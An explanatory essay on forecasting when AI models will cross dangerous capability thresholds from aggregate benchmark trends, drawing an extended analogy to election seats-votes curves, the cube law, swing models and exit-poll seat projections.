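# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capability Thresholds from Average Benchmark Trends

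## Average benchmark scores, capability thresholds and the forecasts that policies ask for

Forecasting a dangerous capability threshold means estimating when an AI model will first be able to do a specific harmful thing, such as guiding a person with little training through making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models have listed several of these abilities in advance, along with the protections each one requires. Companies that follow a European code of practice must also estimate when their models will have these abilities. But the steadiest measurements of AI progress track general ability, averaged over many tests. It is an open question whether a forecast of the average can also serve as a forecast of one particular ability. Election forecasters have long faced a similar problem in converting a national share of the vote into seats won.

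### Benchmarks and their average

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mock break-ins. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to get into a practice computer system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and the company's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

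A jump like that is hard to interpret. Hacking ability may have grown enormously, or a modest gain may have been enough for models to complete many tasks that had been just out of reach. Scores on the same test can also rise by only 24 more points. Once models score close to full marks, a benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

The research group Epoch AI deals with both problems by combining tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an aggregate index, one number that summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks, works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one, and gives a higher index to models that do well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ECI is a fitted scale,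 not a plain mean, but it serves the same purpose as an average.

Combining benchmarks makes sense only if they rank models in broadly the same order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI gives this strong correlation as its reason for having a single index. Progress in one ability could still differ considerably from progress in the others. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so for a typical pair, one benchmark's ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in the other's.

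The index moves more smoothly than its parts, partly because random errors cancel. The toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor* treats each score as a function of the model's ability plus noise specific to that benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise on each of 41 benchmarks is typically 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the error in their mean is 5 divided by the square root of 41, or about 0.8 points. Real errors are not fully independent. For example, a developer that tunes its models for tests will raise many scores together, so averaging reduces the error by less than this calculation suggests.

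A combined index can also rise smoothly while any one of the abilities underneath it changes abruptly. When Epoch AI plots the expected score on a benchmark against the index, the result is an S-curve, flat while the tasks are too hard, steep through the middle and flat again near full marks. Some of the curves are much steeper than others. For example, suppose a model with an index of 150 gets half the tasks right on each of two benchmarks. On the steeper one, a model at 145 might score 18% and a model at 155 might score 82%. On the shallower one, the same two models might score 38% and 62%. Because the steep stretches fall at different places on the scale, scores on some benchmarks rise quickly while others level off, and the combination climbs steadily.

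### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds and publicly commits to certain steps when a model reaches one. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since loosened this commitment, and now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the general form of these commitments: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary.

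A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares it with other kinds of threshold in its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. A limit on the estimated risk itself, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators use such limits, but they have decades of accident data, and nobody has the equivalent for AI. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

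Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an AI system crosses a biology threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For cyberattacks, OpenAI reserves its top level, Critical, for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Both are level thresholds, defined by what a model can do. For automated AI research, Anthropic also has a rate threshold, defined by how fast AI is improving. Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly owes much to AI doing the research.

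The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the framework. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High, the second-highest level, until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, the level above, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so those safeguards must be ready before the model is finished.

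These policies are less precise than the word "threshold" suggests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found that companies often defined the risk they would tolerate with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition. This is a problem for forecasters as well as regulators, because a forecast needs an event that people can later agree did or did not happen. California's SB-53 nonetheless allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

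### The duty to forecast

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can meet them by following a Code of Practice or show compliance another way. The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the part of the Code on severe risks would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

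Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the forecasting duty. Signatories sort each major risk into tiers, much like the levels in the companies' own frameworks. For every risk with tiers, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and work done jointly with other providers. Signatories must justify the estimate, including its underlying assumptions and uncertainties. Because the estimate starts from the highest tier already reached, signatories must forecast the next tier up whenever a model reaches a new one.

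Measure 1.1 lets signatories choose their method, so they may use benchmark trends but are not required to. A recital in the same chapter leans towards extrapolation, because in it signatories recognise that they should consider current research and development trajectories when identifying risks.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example framework with a form for these estimates. The developer fills in the probability of exceeding its current highest cyber tier within some number of months, followed by the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the forecast. The stated purpose is to have protections ready in time. Completed versions are harder to find. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, includes tiers for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control, but no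 dates. The fuller version may well contain dates, but outsiders cannot tell from the summary, so they cannot check afterwards how good the estimates were.

Forecasts can also enter a framework more directly, as the basis for a developer's decision to treat a threshold as reached. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the filing concerned the company's expected rate of progress, while the earlier document concerned a single model.

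### What early and late forecasts cost

Timing matters because safeguards take a long time to build. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get around a model's protections. The method had to do at least as well against the company's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic finished on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and well ahead of its January 2027 target. This was one component of one set of safeguards. Karnofsky lists others, such as preventing determined outsiders from stealing a model, that could take a great deal of advance planning or that nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

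OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of how short notice can disrupt a developer's work. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. The next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work on Astra wherever stricter security controls were not yet in place. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, a hold on its largest planned training run of that type, and "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company was responding both to Astra and to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though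 each new model could reach High, so it had anticipated the general trend, but it still did not have every control ready for the next level.

In that case the developer bore much of the burden. If a developer never notices that a model has crossed a threshold, the burden falls on everyone else, because people can use the dangerous ability without the protections meant to accompany it.

Forecasting a threshold too early does less harm than forecasting it too late, but it still has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Strict filters and identity checks also turn away some legitimate biologists and security researchers. Karnofsky argues that the expected damage a safeguard prevents should outweigh its drawbacks, including delays to beneficial uses. He looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing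 more than $100 billion of harm, which suggests that the damage prevented can be much larger than the drawbacks.

A probability distribution is more useful here than a single date because the best date to be ready by depends on how the harm of being late compares with the harm of being early. Suppose each month of being ready too early causes a loss of E and each month of being ready too late causes a loss of L. The expected loss is lowest if the developer aims to be ready by the date when the chance that the threshold has been crossed reaches E/(E + L). If the two losses are equal, that is the median date. If a month late is four times as bad as a month early, it is the date with a 20% chance. If it is nine times as bad, it is the date with a 10% chance, which is the lowest percentile on METR's form. These ratios are illustrative, and no developer appears to have published its own. A developer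 that plans around its median forecast implicitly treats a month without safeguards as no worse than a month of unnecessary ones.

### A two-point miss

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability appears when a model's index reaches 160. A forecaster predicts that the next model will score 159, and it scores 161. This is a very good forecast of the index, because two points is a tenth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But the safeguards depended on whether the model would reach 160, and the forecaster got that wrong. A second forecaster who predicted 175 would have missed the score by fourteen points but correctly predicted that the model would cross the threshold. A small error can reverse the answer when the margin, the distance between a capability and the threshold, is narrow. Actual thresholds are also not marked on the index, so a forecaster has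 to estimate how a particular ability relates to the average, which adds another possible error.

Election forecasters face the same problem. A polling average that misses the national vote by two points is respectably accurate. But if the polls underestimate a party by two points in every district, that party wins each district where it was forecast to fall less than two points short of the winning share, which can be enough to change the government. Political scientists describe the link between votes and seats with a seats-votes curve, which they can test on decades of results. For AI, the index corresponds to the national vote and each dangerous capability to a district. Nobody seems to have published a full transfer of these methods to AI thresholds, so applying them here is not an established technique. A legislature may have hundreds of seats, so a forecaster's errors in opposite directions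 can cancel out and leave the total about right. This doesn't work for a safety framework with a handful of thresholds, because a false alarm about biology doesn't make up for a missed crossing in cyber.

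## How a share of the vote becomes a share of seats

A seats-votes curve shows what share of the seats a party would win at each share of the vote. It is most useful where each district elects one representative and the candidate with the most votes wins, as in Britain and the United States. There, a party's seats depend on where its votes are as well as how many it has. Most of the theory assumes two parties, so a party wins a district by getting more than 50% of the votes there.

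### A curve from ten districts

An election result gives only one point on the curve. To find the others, an analyst has to assume how each district would have voted if the party had done better or worse overall. *Gerrymandering Metrics* (Duchin, 2018) describes the standard assumption, uniform swing, in which every district's vote moves by the same number of points as the overall vote. The analyst adds one point to the party's share in every district, counts the seats, and repeats.

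The table below does this for an invented country with ten districts of equal size. The party won 48% of the vote and four seats. The other columns show what would have happened if it had won 50%, 52% or 55%.

| District | 48% overall (actual) | 50% (+2) | 52% (+4) | 55% (+7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| 2 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 40 |
| 3 | 39 | 41 | 43 | 46 |
| 4 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 51 |
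| 5 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 54 |
| 6 | 49 | 51 | 53 | 56 |
| 7 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 59 |
| 8 | 57 | 59 | 61 | 64 |
| 9 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| 10 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 80 |
| **Seats won** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **7** |

Each district changes hands at a specific share of the overall vote: District 6 at 49%, District 5 at 51%, District 4 at 54% and District 3 at 59%. Between those values the party's seat total stays the same, so the curve rises in steps. Each step is one seat high, but some are much longer than others. The party gains two seats if its vote rises from 48.5% to 51.5%, but none if it rises from 54.5% to 58.5%.

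Actual staircases can have very long steps. In Ohio's congressional election of 2016, Republicans won 58% of the vote and 75% of the seats. Duchin's curve for that election suggests that they could have dropped eight points, to 50% of the vote, without losing a seat. At the other extreme, if every district were identical, the staircase would rise in a single step at 50%, and a party slightly ahead would win every seat.

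A party's share of seats changes by whole seats, but in a large legislature these steps are small enough that a smooth curve is a reasonable approximation for many purposes. One seat in a house of 650 is about 0.15% of the total.

### The cube law

The best-known smooth curve is the cube law. If V is a party's share of the two-party vote and S is its share of the seats, the law is

S/(1 − S) = (V/(1 − V))³

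The fraction on each side is the odds, or one party's share divided by the other's. If the parties split the vote 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5. The cube of 1.5 is about 3.4, so the larger party gets about 3.4 seats for each one its opponent gets, or 77% of the total. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of the vote adds about three percentage points of seats, so a party with 51% of the vote gets 53% of the seats.

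James Parker Smith, a barrister and former MP, set out the rule in 1910 in evidence to a Royal Commission on electoral systems. According to Nuffield College's *Cube rule*, the commission left it out of its final report, and hardly anyone read the appendix that contained it. David Butler came across it forty years later as a research student. He found that it worked surprisingly well for the British elections of 1931, 1935 and 1945, and realised he could use it to convert opinion polls into seats. His 1950 article about it in *The Economist* caught Winston Churchill's attention. That year the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Alan Stuart published what became the most widely cited paper on the law.

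Political scientists at first applied the cube law to other countries, usually using only a handful of elections and without comparing it to a rival formula. Tufte tested it properly in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Two-Party Systems* (1973). Taking logarithms of both sides turns the cube law into a straight line with a slope of exactly 3 that passes through the point where both parties have half the votes and half the seats. Tufte fitted such lines to elections in Britain, New Zealand, the United States and three American states. The law held for Britain between 1945 and 1970, where the fitted slope was 2.88, but failed the other six tests. For anyone who wanted a crude rule for all two-party systems, Tufte suggested 2.5 percentage points of seats per percentage point of votes.

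His second objection matters more for forecasting. A single formula for every country cannot account for two quantities that differ between countries. Responsiveness, also called the swing ratio, is the slope of the curve, or how many points of seat share a party gains per point of vote share. Bias shifts the whole curve sideways in favour of one party. Tufte estimated that the Democrats needed about 61% of the vote to win half the seats in the New Jersey state legislature between 1926 and 1947. A forecaster who knew the slope perfectly but assumed no bias would have predicted the wrong winner in many of those elections.

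### Deriving the slope

The cube law worked in Britain because of how much British constituencies differed from one another. The derivation takes only a few steps.

Let V be the party's average share across all districts, and write its share in any one district as V + d, where d is a fixed local difference, positive in the party's strongholds and negative in its opponent's. The party wins the district if V + d is more than 0.5, or in other words if d is more than 0.5 − V. Now suppose that the local differences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The share of districts that the party wins is then

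S = Φ((V − 0.5)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. This is an S-curve, steepest where V is 0.5. Its slope there is

1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ

The slope is steep when the districts are very alike, because σ is small and many of them are near 50% at the same time, and shallow when they are very different.

*So What Went Wrong with the Electoral System?* (Curtice, 2010) reports that Kendall and Stuart showed σ has to be about 13.7 percentage points for the cube law to hold. Putting 0.137 into the formula gives a slope of 2.9, compared with exactly 3 for the cube law at 50%. The two curves are almost indistinguishable in any ordinary election.

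Suppose a party wins 52% of the two-party vote in a house of 650 seats where no other party wins anything. The normal curve gives it Φ(0.02/0.137), which is 55.8% of the seats, or 363. The cube law gives it 56.0%, or 364. Either way, a party two points above half the vote ends up 38 or 39 seats above half the house. In a close election, a one-point error in forecasting the vote therefore becomes an error of around 19 seats, even if the forecaster knows the curve perfectly.

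The factor shrinks as the election becomes more one-sided. With the same σ, it is about 2.2 when a party has 60% of the vote and about 1.0 when it has 70%. Polling errors therefore distort a seat forecast most when the race is close.

The smooth formula also does fairly well on the ten invented districts, whose vote shares have a standard deviation of 13.8 points. It gives 5.6 seats at 52% of the vote and 6.4 at 55%, compared with 6 and 7 in the table. It cannot reproduce the long stretch between 54% and 59% where the seat count stays flat, because a bell curve has no gaps.

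### The density of close districts

The normal distribution is convenient, but the main result doesn't depend on it. When a party's vote rises slightly everywhere, the only seats it gains are those where it was just short of 50%. The slope of the seats-votes curve is therefore the density of districts at the line. If f is the density of the local differences, then

dS/dV = f(0.5 − V)

If 3% of all districts are within one point of changing hands in a party's favour, a one-point gain wins that party another 3% of the seats, so the responsiveness is 3. Districts where the party has 20% or 80% of the vote count towards its average vote share but do not affect the responsiveness.

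Two countries can therefore have the same standard deviation and very different slopes. If a party in a tied election has 36.3% of the vote in half the districts and 63.7% in the other half, the standard deviation is 13.7 points, as Kendall and Stuart required, but no district is near 50%. The party could gain 13 points without winning another seat, while a gain of 14 would win it every seat.

Brady and Grofman, in *Modelling the determinants of swing ratio and bias in US House elections*, tracked the density and the slope over 130 years. They counted a seat as competitive if the Democratic share was between 45% and 55%, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the proportion of competitive seats and the slope. In 1850, 59% of seats were competitive and the slope was 5.2. By 1910 the figures were 36% and 3.2, and by 1970 they were 11% and 1.3. Since the competitive band is ten points wide,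 dividing the percentage of competitive seats by ten should give a rough estimate of the slope. The estimates for the three years are 5.9, 3.6 and 1.1, all fairly close to the actual slopes.

That correlation is weaker evidence about elections than it looks. Brady and Grofman calculated each slope by applying a uniform swing to the same district results they used to count the competitive seats, so the two numbers were almost certain to agree. A better check is to compare a slope from one election's districts with the slope across several actual elections. Tufte did this for the House of Representatives in the late 1960s. Starting from the 1968 results, he found that adding one point to the Democratic vote in every district gained the party four of the 435 seats, and adding two points gained nine, which is a slope of about 1. The slope across the elections of 1966, 1968 and 1970 was 0.7, with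 a standard error of 0.23. Three elections are not many, but both methods put the slope far below the figure of about 2 that had been normal in American elections.

### When marginal seats disappear

The slope changes with the number of close districts. Britain is the standard example. Curtice defines a marginal seat as one where the Conservative share of the combined Conservative and Labour vote would be between 45% and 55% if the two parties were tied nationally. The cube law requires about 30% of seats to be marginal. The first four columns below are Curtice's figures. The last two apply the formulas above, the fifth using the standard deviation and the sixth dividing the percentage of marginal seats by ten.

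| Election | Marginal seats | % of Conservative and Labour seats | Standard deviation (points) | Slope from normal curve | Slope from marginal seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 166 | 27.2 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| February 1974 | 119 | 19.9 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1983 | 80 | 13.2 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1997 | 114 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2010 | 85 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

In 1955 the cube law was a good approximation. By 1983 the slope had fallen by about half, and the cube law would have predicted more than twice as many seats changing hands per point of swing as actually did. The normal curve overstates the slope throughout, most of all in 1983. By then the distribution had spread out and also had fewer seats near 50% than a normal curve of the same width.

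Curtice attributes the change to geography, an argument he first made with Michael Steed in 1982. From the late 1950s the Conservatives gained ground in the south, the Midlands and the countryside, while Labour did better in Scotland, the north and the cities, so each party grew stronger where it was already strong. Hodgson and Maloney disagree. In *Why has Britain fewer marginal seats than it used to?*, they argue that the weakening link between class and voting more than cancelled out this divergence, and that the real cause was an advantage for whichever party already held a seat. The dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it matters for predicting whether the marginal seats will come back.

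The lower slope made it harder for a party to turn a lead in votes into a majority. In 1955 the Conservatives led by just over three points in votes and 11 points in seats, which gave them an overall majority of 59. In 2010 they led by seven points in votes but had no majority. Curtice calculated that, on the 2010 electoral map, Labour needed a lead of almost three points to win a majority and the Conservatives needed about eleven. The Conservatives also fell short in 2010 because smaller parties held more than 80 seats and the system had developed a bias towards Labour, which had won a majority of 66 in 2005 with a lead of only three points.

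The proportion of US House seats won by less than five points fell from about 21% in the late 1950s to 13% in 1970. Tufte blamed the politicians who draw the district boundaries. There was no such fall in the Senate, where the boundaries are state borders that nobody can redraw. But redistricting can't be the whole explanation, since Brady and Grofman found that competitive House seats had been declining for at least 70 years.

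Simulation is a cleaner test because it can change the boundaries without moving the voters. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) compared the congressional map drawn after the 2020 census with 5,000 computer-drawn maps for each state that followed the same legal rules but ignored party advantage. The actual map had 34 seats where the expected vote was between 47.5% and 52.5%, while the neutral maps had 50 on average. With fewer close districts, an extra point of the national vote was worth 7.8 seats on the actual map, compared with 9.2 on the neutral ones.

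The number of marginal seats can also rise again quickly. Britain's 2024 election produced 115 seats with a winning margin of 5% of the vote or less, 48 more than in 2019, according to the House of Commons Library's *A large rise in marginal seats*. This count uses a different definition from Curtice's and includes contests between any two parties, so the figures can't be added to the table. But they suggest that a slope estimated at one election may be out of date by the next.

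### Slopes in practice

Estimates of responsiveness range from below 1 to above 4, even among places with the same voting rules. Some of the widest variation is between American states. In *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states*, Nagle and Ramsay (2020) calculated responsiveness for 11 states by applying the results of many past statewide elections to the congressional districts drawn in 2011.

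| Place and period | Points of seats per point of votes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1945–1970 | 2.8 | Tufte |
| New Zealand, 1946–1969 | 2.3 | Tufte |
| US House, 1948–1970 | 1.9 | Tufte |
| New York legislature, 1934–1966 | 1.3 | Tufte |
| New Jersey legislature, 1947–1969 | 3.7 | Tufte |
| US House, map after 2020 census | 1.8 | Kenny and colleagues |
| Ohio, 2011 congressional map | 4.5 | Nagle and Ramsay |
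| Tennessee, 2011 congressional map | 0.8 | Nagle and Ramsay |

A single slope can be misleading even for one map. North Carolina's 2011 map packed Democrats into three districts and left ten that were fairly safe for Republicans. When Democrats have 45% of the statewide vote, the slope is close to zero, because they would still lose all ten after a small gain. At 51.5% the slope is 4.0, because several of those districts are competitive. A forecaster who had seen only elections near 45% would have concluded that votes hardly affected seats there.

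Ohio's 4.5 differs from Duchin's flat stretch for the same state partly because the methods differ. Duchin started from one congressional election and counted whole seats. Nagle and Ramsay averaged over many statewide elections and gave each party a fraction of a seat in close districts, so a district expected to split evenly counts as half a seat for each. This averaging smooths the jumps between whole seats into a slope, and the result depends on how much averaging the analyst does.

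The curve needs rethinking when there are more than two parties. Linzer, in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Multiparty Systems* (2012), estimated a separate slope for each party. In Canada's 1979 election it was about 2 for the two largest parties, 1.8 for the New Democrats and only 0.7 for the small Social Credit Party. The two-party version can fail badly, as it did for Britain in 2024. Labour's share of the vote rose by 1.7 points and the party gained 211 seats, according to University of Exeter's *Small changes in turnout could substantially alter election results in the future* (2025). Dividing the rise in Labour's share of seats by the rise in its share of the vote gives a slope of 19, which is meaningless as a measure of responsiveness, because Labour gained most of those seats when the Conservative vote collapsed. The gap between the top two candidates decides each seat,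 and a party's national share is a poor guide to that gap when its main rival is losing votes to several others.

Colorado is the simplest of Nagle and Ramsay's cases, with two evenly matched parties, a nearly straight curve and seven districts, three of them competitive. They put its responsiveness at 3.3, though a summary table in the same paper lists 3.9. At 3.3, a swing of 5 points in the statewide vote moves the expected seat share by 16.5 points, or about 1.2 of the seven seats. The actual seat share can only move in steps of one seat, or 14.3 points, and the same swing could flip no seats, one or more than one, depending on how close the competitive districts are. The slope describes the average over many such swings, which is good enough for a house of 650 but much less so for a delegation of seven.

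## Swing models, seat totals and single seats

To turn a national poll into seats, a forecaster needs a rule for how much each district's vote will shift. Uniform swing is the simplest rule. No election has ever followed it exactly, but its seat totals have often been accurate. The reasons for that accuracy don't help predict the result in a particular seat.

### Rules for moving the votes

Let v be a party's share of the vote in a district at the last election, V its overall share at that election and V′ its overall share now. Under uniform swing, its new share in the district is

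v′ = v + (V′ − V)

Under proportional swing, it is

v′ = v × (V′/V)

Under proportional swing, a party that loses a quarter of its national vote also loses a quarter of its vote in every district, so it loses the most points where it was strongest. Uniform and proportional swing can both be written as a straight line, v′ = a + bv, where v is the party's old vote share in a district and v′ is its new one. The slope b is 1 under uniform swing and less than 1 under proportional swing if the party is losing votes.

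Stochastic uniform swing adds a random local error, e, which differs from district to district and averages zero:

v′ = v + (V′ − V) + e

This is a simplified form of a model that Andrew Gelman and Gary King published in 1994. Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2018), in *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies*, give the full version, which replaces v with an estimate built from the district's past votes, its candidates and a lasting local effect. The forecast for a district is now a probability. If e follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the party's chance of winning a two-party contest is

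Φ((v + V′ − V − 0.5)/σ)

The table applies this to the ten invented districts from the previous section, assuming the party's vote share falls from 48% to 36%. The σ of 4 percentage points is illustrative.

| District | Before | Uniform (−12) | Proportional (×0.75) | Chance of winning (stochastic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 11 | 17.3 | 0% |
| 2 | 33 | 21 | 24.8 | 0% |
| 3 | 39 | 27 | 29.3 | 0% |
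| 4 | 44 | 32 | 33.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 47 | 35 | 35.3 | 0% |
| 6 | 49 | 37 | 36.8 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 52 | 40 | 39.0 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 57 | 45 | 42.8 | 11% |
| 9 | 63 | 51 | 47.3 | 60% |
| 10 | 73 | 61 | 54.8 | 99.7% |
| **Seats** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **1.7** |

Uniform and proportional swing produce different winners only in District 9. The stochastic version gives the party a 60% chance of winning there, which describes a two-point lead (51% to 49%) better than simply predicting a win.

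Katz and colleagues tested uniform swing on 646 American state legislative elections. For each election, they added the actual statewide swing to the previous district results and compared the predicted share of seats with the real one. The median error was zero to four decimal places, and half of the errors lay between −2.5 and +2.1 percentage points of seats. Errors were no bigger for large swings than for small ones. But the test used the true statewide vote, which nobody has before an election, and it scored only seat totals, not how many individual districts were predicted correctly.

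DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing partisan symmetry*, object that uniform swing allows for only one of the many ways a vote can shift by a given amount. A party could gain two points overall by gaining ten points in a fifth of the districts and none in the rest. Its gain in seats would then depend on whether that fifth included the close districts.

### The British record

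In *Uniform swing versus proportional swing*, Pack applied both rules to three British elections using the actual change in each party's national vote, so the errors in the table include no polling error. A plus sign means the rule predicted too many seats for the party.

| Election | Party | Seats won | Uniform swing error | Proportional swing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Conservative | 165 | +42 | +42 |
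| 1997 | Labour | 418 | −23 | −24 |
| 1997 | Liberal Democrat | 46 | −18 | −17 |
| 2001 | Conservative | 166 | +15 | +11 |
| 2001 | Labour | 412 | −10 | −11 |
| 2001 | Liberal Democrat | 52 | −5 | −1 |
| 2005 | Conservative | 197 | −13 | −16 |
| 2005 | Labour | 355 | +14 | +16 |
| 2005 | Liberal Democrat | 62 | 0 | +6 |

Neither rule is clearly better. On average, uniform swing missed the government's majority by more than 30 seats, because each seat wrongly moved from the government to the opposition changes the majority by two. The worst errors came in 1997, when the Liberal Democrats' vote fell slightly but they won many more seats. That election was a landslide, so an error of 42 seats in the Conservative total didn't change the predicted winner. Pack points out in *Election 2010* that the same error in a close election could mean predicting the wrong winner.

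Uniform swing worked much better in 2017. Given the true vote shares and a separate swing for Scotland, it came within five seats of the right total for every party, according to Prospect's *The most unpredictable election ever?* (2019), written by a member of the team behind Britain's exit poll. It was much less accurate about which seats each party won. Areas that had voted to leave the European Union swung very differently from areas that had voted to remain.

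Uniform swing came close to the number of Liberal Democrats elected in 2015, even though a uniform fall in the party's vote was arithmetically impossible. The party lost 16 points nationally, about two-thirds of its vote, but had started with less than 16% in 170 constituencies. Proportional swing would have left it with no seats. Five months before the election, Kellner (2014), then president of the polling company YouGov, had called uniform swing "worse than useless" in *Uniform swing, RIP*.

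### Why local errors cancel

Uniform swing applies the average change in vote share to every district. In practice, some districts swing more than the average and others less, so the differences offset each other. A party will win some seats it was projected to lose narrowly and lose some it was projected to win narrowly. If the two kinds of error are about equal in number, the seat total hardly changes.

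Suppose a forecaster predicts that a party will get exactly 50% of the two-party vote in each of 100 seats, with independent local errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points. The party has an even chance of winning each seat, so a forecaster who names a winner in every seat will get about 50 wrong. The party's seat total is far more predictable. It averages 50 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 seats, so the party will win between 40 and 60 seats about 95% of the time.

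More generally, if the party has probability p of winning a seat and the seats are independent, the variance of its total is the sum of p(1 − p) over all seats. Safe seats add almost nothing, since p is close to 0 or 1. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of toss-ups, so it shrinks as a share of the total as toss-ups are added. Adding seats doesn't make any single seat easier to call, and the forecaster will still be wrong about a toss-up half the time.

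Local differences don't always cancel out. In 2015 the Conservatives won 11 more seats than the uniform calculation gave them, and without those seats David Cameron would have had no majority. The Prospect article attributes almost all of the 11 to MPs first elected in 2010, who had built up a personal following before standing again. Newly won seats are often marginal, so this extra support would have fallen disproportionately where a few votes could decide the result.

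### Adding up the probabilities

A forecaster who has a party's probability of winning each seat can estimate its total by counting the seats where it is ahead or by adding up the probabilities. Britain's exit poll does the second. Interviewers question nearly 20,000 voters as they leave about 140 polling stations, returning where possible to the stations used last time so that they can measure change. According to Kuha (2015), the poll's statistician, the team then works out how each party's gains and losses vary between types of constituency, uses that pattern to predict vote shares everywhere, converts the shares into each party's chance of winning each seat, and adds up the chances.

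Fisher (2013) gives the formula for the conversion. If the leading party in a constituency has a predicted share of m percent, and another party has s percent, the formula first gives that party a score of

r = exp(−((m − s)/4)^1.5)

The party's probability of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the parties' scores. The leader's score is always 1. If Labour is on 40%, the Conservatives on 36% and the Liberal Democrats on 24%, their scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.0003, and Labour has a 73% chance. Between two parties, a one-point lead gives the leader a 53% chance and an eight-point lead gives 94%. John Curtice and David Firth, who devised the formula, chose the constants 4 and 1.5 by experimenting on the 2001 election results. The probabilities were well calibrated in 2005 and 2010, meaning that parties with a 70% chance won about 70% of the time.

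Counting the seats where a party leads can give a very different answer. Suppose a party is two points ahead in 60 seats and two points behind in another 20. Counting leads gives it 60 of the 80 seats. Under the exit poll's formula, a two-point lead gives only a 59% chance of winning, so the party should expect to win about 35 of the seats where it leads and 8 of the others, or 43.5 in all. Counting ignores the size of each lead, so it gets the total right only when the party's narrow leads and narrow deficits roughly balance. A party doing unusually well may have many more of one than the other.

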